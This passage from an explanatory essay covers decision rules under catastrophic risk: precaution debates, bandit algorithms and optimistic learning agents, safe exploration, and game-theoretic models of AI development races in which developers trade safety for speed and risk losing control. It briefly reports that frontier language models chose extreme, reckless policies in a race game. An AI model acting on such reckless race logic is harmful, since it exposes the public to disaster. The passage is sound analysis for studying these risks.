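Gardiner addresses the possibility of miraculous benefits by limiting his principle to cases where the chooser cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. Suppose a cautious option guarantees a utility of 60, and a risky one yields 65 at best and −400 at worst. Someone using the Hurwicz rule takes the risk only if her optimism weight is above about 0.99. If the best case is worth 1,000 instead of 65, a weight above about 0.33 is enough. Gardiner's principle supports caution in the first case but doesn't apply in the second, because it's hard to claim that someone cares little about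 a possible gain of 940 units.

Sunstein considers the objection that this makes the principle trivial, since everyone would prevent a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. The arithmetic partly supports the objection, because in the first case nearly every optimism weight leads to the same choice as maximin. But officials can get even easy cases wrong if they count only the dangers they can measure. Farber reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

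The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition more strongly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. Caution would then be right even if it meant giving up a miracle. But this goes well beyond caring little for extra gains, and a regulator would have to explain to people who badly need the miracle why it cannot outweigh the danger.

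Requiring threats to be realistic keeps far-fetched disasters from dictating policy, and regulators should require the same of potential benefits. To apply this test, they need at least a rough sense of what is likely, even when they cannot give a number. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single principle of this kind can capture what people mean by precaution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation does better.

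Gardiner believes that climate change meets his conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein answers that drastic cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. They disagree more about how much people would lose by following maximin than about the rule itself, and that loss varies from person to person. Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops. Well-fed people may care little about cheaper food, but it could be the most important gain for hungry people, who may not find the minimum that a ban guarantees them acceptable.

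## Optimism as a way of learning, and why it fails when mistakes cannot be undone

Optimism has much better support when someone chooses among the same options many times and sees the result of each choice than when they decide only once, as a regulator usually does about a technology. Computer scientists have proved that an optimistic rule gives good results for repeated choices, under conditions that their proofs specify.

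### Trying whatever might be best

The standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and plays one on each turn. If she always plays the machine with the best record, she may miss a better one that began with a run of bad luck. If she keeps testing them all equally, she wastes turns on bad machines. Her regret here is the total reward she can expect to lose by not playing the best machine every time.

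Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", for rewards between 0 and 1. The gambler plays each machine once. From then on she plays the machine with the highest score, which is

observed average + √(2 ln(*t*) / *n*),

where *t* is the number of plays so far on all machines and *n* is the number on the machine in question.

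Suppose she has made 100 plays. A well-tested machine has averaged 0.6 over 90 plays, so it scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92. A little-tested one has averaged 0.4 over 10 plays, so it scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36. She plays the little-tested machine despite its lower average. If it keeps averaging 0.4, its score falls below the other's after 25 more plays, and she goes back to the well-tested machine.

The square root is a margin of error. For a given number of plays on a machine, the chance that its true average lies above its score is at most 1 in *t*⁴, or 1 in 100 million when *t* is 100. The margin shrinks as she plays the machine and grows slowly while she plays others. A neglected machine's score therefore eventually rises enough for her to try it again, as *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011) explains. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*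 (2025) uses a slightly narrower margin and describes the score as an optimistic estimate of the reward.

UCB1 is far less extreme than maximax, which would rank the two machines equally if both could pay 1 on the next play. UCB1 is closer to gamma-maximax because it compares the highest average payoff that is still credible for each machine, given the evidence.

### Why a wrong hope corrects itself

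With two machines whose true averages differ by Δ, Auer and colleagues' theorem limits the gambler's expected regret after *N* plays to

8 ln(*N*)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

With more machines, she adds up these terms for all the inferior ones. If the gap is 0.2, the limit on regret is 369 after 10,000 plays, whereas playing the worse machine every time would produce a regret of 2,000. After a million plays the limit is 553, compared with 200,000. Earlier work by Lai and Robbins had shown that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no rule can improve much on this rate of growth.

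The gambler can play the worse machine for three reasons. The better machine may have had very bad luck, the worse one may have had very good luck, or she may have tested the worse one so little that its margin of error still covers the gap. Luck this extreme becomes so rare that it accounts for only about four plays in total. Lack of testing stops being a reason after about 8 ln(*N*)/Δ² plays of the worse machine, because its margin of error is then at most half the gap.

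So if she overestimates a machine, she plays it and collects the evidence she needs to correct her estimate. If she underestimates one, she may stop playing it and never find out. For example, if she subtracted the margin instead of adding it, the two machines in the example would score 0.28 and −0.56. She would keep playing the well-tested machine even if the other had a true average of 0.9, because she would collect no more evidence about the other.

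Random testing can also collect the evidence. Auer and colleagues proved that a gambler who usually plays the machine with the best record, but tests machines at random at a decreasing rate, also makes mistakes less and less often, provided she knows a minimum size for the gap between the best machine and the next best. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, random testing was almost always best when well tuned, but deteriorated quickly when poorly tuned. A refined version of UCB1 usually did about as well as the well-tuned version and needed no tuning. This supports optimism as a convenient way to explore, which is a more modest claim than that the best case deserves extra weight.

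### Optimistic agents in unfamiliar worlds

A slot machine is the same after every play, but many actions change what a person can do next. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, extended optimism to such cases. Their agent, a program that acts and receives rewards, starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how its world works, one of which is true. It then repeats three steps:

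1. It finds the hypothesis and plan that together promise the highest total reward, counting later rewards for less.
2. It follows that plan as long as its observations agree with the hypothesis.
3. When an observation contradicts the hypothesis, it deletes every hypothesis that the evidence has refuted and starts again.

If nothing in the world is random, the agent eventually acts as well as possible from then on. The list of hypotheses is finite, so contradictions must eventually stop. After that, the agent's current hypothesis correctly predicts everything it experiences. That hypothesis also predicts at least as much reward as the true one, so the agent must be getting the highest total reward still possible.

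Sunehag and Hutter also give an upper bound on how long this takes. Suppose the list has ten hypotheses, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 10 per cent less. There are then at most about 230 steps on which the agent's total reward falls short of the best available by more than a tenth of the largest conceivable total.

In a partly random world, observations rarely refute a hypothesis outright, so the agent drops any hypothesis that makes its history far less probable than the best-fitting one does. With 11 hypotheses and a cut-off ratio of one-thousandth, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping the true hypothesis. If it keeps the true hypothesis, it eventually comes within any chosen margin, however small, of the best available total.

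Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, defend this behaviour as rational in a weakened sense. Under their axioms, an optimist may accept either side of a bet, which can lead to a guaranteed loss, as in Elga's rain bets. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent doesn't hold several bets at once, and that it may learn a bet's outcome only by accepting it. What it learns from an early loss can then bring larger gains later.

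One of their examples can be used to calculate how much later choices matter. One option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another between 0.2 and 0.85. An optimist chooses the second because its best possible return is higher. Suppose, for simplicity, that the narrow option always returns 0.75, and that the wide one has a fixed return, equally likely to be anywhere in its range, and one trial reveals it. That trial loses 0.225 on average compared with the narrow option, so the wide option is a worse bet for someone who chooses only once. The wide option beats 0.75 only 15 per cent of the time, and then by only 0.05 on average, so the trial adds less than 0.008 to the expected value of each later choice. These gains make up for the initial loss only if at least 30 more choices follow.

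### Traps

Sunehag and Hutter's guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from the position it has already reached. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could meet this standard by destroying itself, since no later action could improve its position. UCB1's guarantee is stronger because it counts losses from the start, but it assumes that no single play can lose more than 1 and that all the machines remain available afterwards.

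Even a small chance of ruin on each trial is dangerous, because learning takes many trials. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the theorem allows about 1,850 plays of the worse machine in the first 10,000. If each of those plays carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, a gambler would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving them all. Under UCB1 she never completely stops testing the worse machine, so if she played for ever she would certainly be ruined.

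*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a much more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. These agents eventually do as well as possible from their current position in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) had defined a strong version of this standard and a weaker one that requires it only on average over time.

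The theorem assumes that no strategy can earn close to the maximum reward forever in the true environment. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will either experience it or lose the ability to bring it about, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that meet the optimality standard only on average.

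The proof depends on the fact that experience can never rule out the hypothesis that one more attempt at something will bring the highest reward forever. To do well even if this is true, the agent has to keep trying everything. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

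The theorem applies to optimistic agents and to agents that explore in other ways, because the trouble comes from insisting on eventual success in every possible environment. Sunehag and Hutter's agent can avoid the theorem because its list of hypotheses is finite, although the first plan it follows may still destroy it. An agent would also count as "incapacitated" if it built defences so good that its risk of destruction fell towards zero, so the word is too gloomy for some of the cases it covers.

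Maximising expected utility is one way to avoid this problem, but it gives up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 at first and 1 after some unknown date, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will never come. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth more than ignoring it. After it has failed at step 100, however, another attempt is too unlikely to succeed to justify giving up the 0.5. The agent may therefore miss a large reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

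Researchers have more often avoided the problem, and much of the theory covers only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies an agent that acts on hypotheses drawn at random according to their probability. The proof that this agent's average regret falls to zero also requires a recoverability assumption.

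### When there are only records to learn from

Optimism can also fail when no mistake is catastrophic, if the chooser will get no further feedback. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment policy from old hospital records, without running new experiments. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) studied this kind of problem in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas an optimistic method would add a bonus.

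The penalty guards against lucky results in small samples. Suppose one treatment has worked in 600 of 1,000 cases, and 20 others, each tried three times, have a true success rate of 30 per cent. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 worked in at least two of its three cases, which makes it look better than the well-tested treatment. A doctor who chose the treatment with the highest observed success rate would almost always pick a bad one, and adding a bonus for uncertainty would make this error more likely. If she subtracts the UCB1 margin instead, the well-tested treatment scores 0.48 and none of the others can score above −1.15.

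Jin and colleagues proved that, with a suitable penalty, the quality of the resulting policy depends on how well the data cover the best course of action, not the others. Their proof assumes that the data come from the environment in which the learner will act, but the data need not cover every possibility. For one widely studied class of problems, no method has a much better worst-case guarantee. Judging methods by their worst case is itself pessimistic, so this result won't persuade someone who rejects worst-case reasoning, but the example of the treatments doesn't depend on that standard.

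Pessimism also has a drawback here. If the best treatment appears in only three records, the doctor will probably pass it over, and nothing she sees later will correct her. Optimistic learners discover their mistakes, which pessimistic learners may never do. Optimism is the better policy when discovering a mistake does little harm and there is time to use the knowledge.

### Exploring within limits

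Researchers studying safe exploration have recently tried to prevent disasters while still allowing learning, but they have to start with some assumption about which actions are safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and no method can do better than guess because nothing indicates which is which. They group the ways around this problem into three types: assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the learner prior knowledge, and giving it outside help.

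Their own agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Relying on a mentor suits a trainee surgeon better than the first people to build a new technology, who have no one experienced to ask.

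Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor but let the agent abstain, which always yields 0. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. They then prove two limits:

- If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss.
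- If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero. Acting may be disastrous, and abstaining teaches it nothing.

The infinite loss is an extreme case, since it arises only if losses have no limit and the average distance of situations from the familiar one is infinite. Liaw and Plaut's solution is useful more widely. Their agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and inside that region it acts unless the evidence establishes that acting is harmful. This confines optimism to situations where a mistake would be bearable. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method called ActSafe that similarly combines optimistic exploration with pessimistic safety constraints.

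An agent can also enlarge its safe region as it learns. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), it starts from a set of states that it knows to be safe. It may add a new state only if

(lowest credible safety of a tested state) − *L* × (distance to the new state) ≥ required safety,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which safety can change. If the tested state has a safety of at least 8, the requirement is 5 and *L* is 1, the agent may move up to 3 units away. Under these assumptions, the chance that it ever enters an unsafe state stays below a limit set in advance.

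The agent eventually reaches an equilibrium, described in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), at which it can neither extend the safe zone nor reduce its uncertainty any further. A much better option may lie outside that zone, but the agent cannot confirm this with any trial it knows to be safe.

### What staged trials can restore

The case for optimism depends on being able to reverse mistakes and learn from them, and a one-time choice that could end in ruin allows neither. A defender of optimism can reply that few real decisions have to be made all at once. A new technology, for example, can go through small trials that do limited damage, reveal problems and leave time to stop.

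This reply is convincing for the earlier launch, which gains 100 or loses 400, with a probability of harm between 5 and 50 per cent and an expected utility between −150 and 75. Suppose a trial costs 2, does another 10 units of damage if the technology is dangerous, and detects the danger 90 per cent of the time. If the probability of harm is *p* and the chooser launches only after a clean trial, her expected utility is

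98(1 − *p*) − (12 + 0.1 × 400)*p* = 98 − 150*p*,

which lies between 23 and 90.5. Both the optimist and the pessimist now prefer the trial to launching at once or waiting. A good trial therefore makes the optimism weight irrelevant, and the case for running it doesn't depend on optimism at all.

The optimism weight matters again if the trial detects only 20 per cent of dangers. The plan's expected utility then lies between −117 and 76.5, and only someone with a weight above 0.60 would prefer it to waiting. Trials can also cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Even with detection back at 90 per cent, the pessimist returns to waiting if a dangerous technology has more than a 13 per cent chance of escaping from the trial and doing its full damage.

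Small trials are least informative about dangers that appear suddenly at full scale. Methods for safe exploration assume that similar situations have similar results. The step of 3 units was safe only because safety could fall by at most 1 per unit. If it actually fell by 4 per unit, the agent's safety would drop to −4, far below the required 5. People who test a technology in stages make the same kind of assumption when they treat a successful small trial as evidence about a much larger one.

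Staging also requires a safe way to stop. Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain without penalty, but for a society, waiting may be dangerous too. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then choose optimistically among the rest. This is sensible if any actions remain. When every action might lead to disaster, as both do in the Heaven or Hell problem, the rule excludes them all, and the agent must judge which disaster is less likely.

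## How competition changes the risks each developer accepts

A developer who would rather test a technology in small stages may still rush because a rival might not wait. The developer's uncertainty is then partly about what the rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem.

### Two developers who can hold or rush

Suppose two developers of a dangerous technology can each hold back or rush. Both lose 100 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The probability of a disaster is 0 if both hold back, 20 per cent if one rushes and 30 per cent if both rush. If there is no disaster, they get 15 each if both held back and 20 each if both rushed. If only one rushed, that developer gets 50 and the other gets 0.

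Rushing alone therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the developer who holds while the other rushes can expect −20. If both rush, each can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16.

| Developer's choice | Rival holds | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 15 | −20 |
| Rush | 20 | −16 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end at −16, although both could have had 15 if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is optimistic or wrong about the odds. When one developer rushes, the other raises the risk by only 10 percentage points by rushing too, because the other 20 points are present whether or not it joins in.

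If the risk of disaster when both developers rush is 35 per cent instead of 30, rushing together is worth −22 to each, and the best reply to a rusher is to hold. One developer then rushes while the other holds, and each would prefer to be the rusher. (They could also choose at random, each rushing with a probability of 5/7.) With one rusher, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. This is lower than the 30 per cent they face when joint rushing is safer, because both then rush.

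*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players in such a race deploy early however large the catastrophe is. In this game, they do so only if the loss from a disaster is small enough. If the loss is more than 140, each developer holds whatever its rival does, because the loss outweighs the gain from rushing. If it is between 125 and 140, each wants to do whatever the other does. But if joining a rusher added nothing to the risk, a developer whose rival rushed would rush too, even if the loss were a million, because the disaster would be equally likely either way. The paper's argument therefore applies to the extent that a developer believes its own restraint would not reduce the risk.

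Without probabilities, a developer that knew its rival would hold could guarantee itself 15 by holding, and the Hurwicz criterion would favour rushing only with an optimism weight above 0.77. If the rival may rush, holding can also end in disaster. Maximin then ranks the two options equally because their worst outcomes are the same, while maximax and every Hurwicz criterion with a positive optimism weight favour rushing because its best outcome is better. The developers create this shared danger themselves, and it disappears if both hold. If they could choose together, maximin would favour holding, and the Hurwicz criterion would favour rushing only with a weight above 0.96.

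### When other people bear the loss

A company's owners usually can't lose more than they have invested, however much damage the company does. Suppose this limits each developer's loss to 10, and other people bear the rest.

| Developer's choice | Rival holds | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 15 | −2 |
| Rush | 38 | 11 |

Rushing is now better than holding by 23 or 13 units, compared with 5 or 4 before. Even joint rushing makes a profit, although outsiders lose an expected 27 units for each developer. The cap also raises the joint risk above which a developer would hold against a rusher from 33 to 73 per cent.

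Full liability reverses the result. If a developer that rushed alone had to compensate its rival as well as bear its own loss, rushing alone would be worth 0, and so would holding while the rival rushed. Holding would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Liability works only if the developer that rushed can pay and the victim survives to collect, so it is least useful for the largest disasters.

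Failing banks face the same incentive in an extreme form. Suppose a bank owes 100 and has assets worth 90. If it takes no risks, its owners get nothing and its creditors get 90. A gamble that leaves it with assets worth 150 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise lowers their average value to 70, but gives the owners an expected 10. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open, and some of them put deposits into risky property ventures. Depositors had little reason to object because their money was insured. Not every weak bank gambles, since supervisors can restrict it and its managers may want to keep their jobs. The debtor in the casino gambled for a similar reason, but she would have borne the loss herself.

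### The most optimistic actor decides

Developers can take too much risk even when none of them is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can start a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

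If the project is really worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is

1 − Φ(1)*ᴺ* ≈ 1 − 0.84*ᴺ*,

which is 58 per cent for five actors. Their estimates are right on average, but the highest of five is on average 1.16 too high. The group therefore acts on its most optimistic estimate, even if every member uses ordinary expected utility.

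Actors who understand this can require more than a positive estimate. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, possible projects are worth 0 on average, and both their values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should proceed only if their own estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1. A majority vote also works. With five voters, the project worth −1 would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

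Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If five actors must all approve a project worth +1, at least one blocks it 58 per cent of the time. This affects safety treaties as well as risky projects, because one state's mistake can block a good treaty that every state must ratify.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against leaking them. They suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than the failures, and that strong pressures to conform may have made such action too rare in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasizes the concession. The calculation also assumes that developers'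 errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same research may make the same mistakes. Adding more of them then raises the risk less, but a vote among them also provides less protection.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of a race to build AI, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* self-interested teams that differ in ability. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

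A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If a team is certain that a rival will otherwise succeed, it gets 1 − *e* by letting the rival win, so it should accept any risk of disaster below *e* to win instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. In this model, a team certain of a rival's success would accept a 10% risk if its enmity were just over 0.1.

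Armstrong and colleagues find that the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, depends on what the teams know.

- If nobody knows any capabilities, including their own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's success. The cut also adds ε/*n* to its risk of causing a disaster, because it wins one race in *n* anyway. The two effects balance at this value of *s*.
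- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk.
- If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. That is just enough risk to make it pointless for the second team to cut corners and overtake.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the winner runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives these risks:

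| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because capability then matters more than cutting corners. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, while additional teams usually increase it. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then less likely to win.

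Throughout the table, the race is safest when teams have no information about capabilities. Publishing everyone's capabilities can make the race either safer or more dangerous. If capabilities are private, the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak, whereas if they are public, even a strong winner cuts corners on safety when the second team is close behind.

Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real developers, so these figures are not forecasts. The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, that each team chooses only once, and that enough effort can make the technology completely safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes disaster hits every team equally. A firm with limited liability would have a further reason to take risks.

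### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best team always wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, as before, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

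Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In one example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6.

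Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases.

| Gap to the leader | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Space race: high risk |
| Large | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four cases as illustrations, so the cases make the mechanism plausible but can't test it. States that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty also received help with civilian nuclear power and risked retaliation if they built weapons, so they had reasons for restraint besides knowing that they were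 behind.

Risk rises further if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each state then has less control over the total danger and less reason to invest in safety. When states have maximum enmity, no knowledge of capabilities and equal responsibility for the outcome, they may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner's choice counted.

### Laggards, and safety that backfires

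In the models so far, states choose only once. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting improves its knowledge but gives the rival a chance to win.

A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, but if it deploys now it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. Deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.69*e*, which is better than the −*e* from waiting if enmity is above about 0.35. If the chance of winning were only 5 per cent, enmity would have to be above 0.69. The most dangerous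 laggard is therefore hostile and has a realistic chance of winning, and it may become more careful if it catches up. A weak laggard gives up, and helping it to catch up would make the race more dangerous.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a close race is the riskiest when capabilities are public. The difference is that a laggard in their model cannot gain by cutting corners, because the leader has already cut enough to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can get lucky, and a state that catches up can wait or use a safer version. In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer.

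Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard holds off, so a modest safety improvement can remove its reason to wait. Similarly, in the game of holding and rushing, when better safeguards cut the joint risk from 35 to 30 per cent, the second developer also rushes and the actual risk rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Larger improvements avoid this. If the safeguards cut the joint risk to 15 per cent, both developers would still rush, but the actual risk would fall from 20 to 15 per cent.

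### What people do in a race

*To regulate or not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race, in which developers must complete a certain number of steps to reach a prize. Those who follow safety procedures pay for them and advance one step per round, while those who ignore them advance faster but may suffer a setback that harms only themselves.

Suppose that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, that only the prize matters, and that a setback destroys it with probability *p*. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer gets the prize with probability 1 − *p*, compared with one-half if it were safe. Against an unsafe rival, it gets the prize with probability (1 − *p*)/2, compared with zero if it were safe. So if *p* is below one-half, a developer does better by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does. If *p* is below one-third, two unsafe developers also collect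 prizes at a faster rate than two safe ones, because they finish in two-thirds of the time. A regulator who forced them to be safe would then slow them down for no benefit, unless a setback harms other people.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a race game. A safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their unsafe choices increased the chance of this, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

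The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. People did not behave differently when the maximum was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 choices by 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last choice. If it was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis, other things being equal. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round were also more likely to make one later.

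The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, those further ahead were less likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that players who are behind are especially reckless. Setbacks also affected only the individual player, so the experiment can't show how people would act if a mistake harmed everyone.

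*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models adopt extreme policies in the same game, while people's choices vary more. This is a reason not to substitute such models for people in research on races.

### Stopping when the rival stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms will push a technology before they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Disaster ends all profits, and its probability per year depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A firm that stops keeps its existing technology, and once both have stopped, there is no further danger.

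A firm should continue alone as long as progress raises its profit each year by a percentage greater than the annual risk of disaster. For example, suppose two firms share a market of fixed size, and a firm that is *d* years ahead has a share of 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.1*d*)), where *e* is again the constant. A one-year lead gives a firm 52.5 per cent of the market. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster after *t* years of development is *t* per cent.

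When the firms are level, further progress by one of them raises its profit at a rate of 5 per cent a year. If each believed that the other was about to stop, it would continue until the risk also reached 5 per cent, after five years. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about four years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, the leading technology always ends up between these two limits. By then the total risk of disaster is between 8 and 12 per cent, and the firms together have gained nothing, because the size of the market hasn't changed.

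The later limit comes from a belief that the rival is about to stop, which is optimistic in a race. Rational firms need not believe this, but they never go further than a firm that does. A firm that stops after three years would lose part of its market to a rival that carries on alone, whereas a firm that stops after five years knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

This reasoning depends on each firm being able to see its rival stop. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast, the firms exceed the five-year limit by a time proportional to the average delay. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse at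 first, because a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

Openness may therefore speed up a decisive race when rivals learn that a competitor is close behind, but it makes stopping safer when they learn quickly and reliably that a competitor has stopped.

### Agreements and races that defeat themselves

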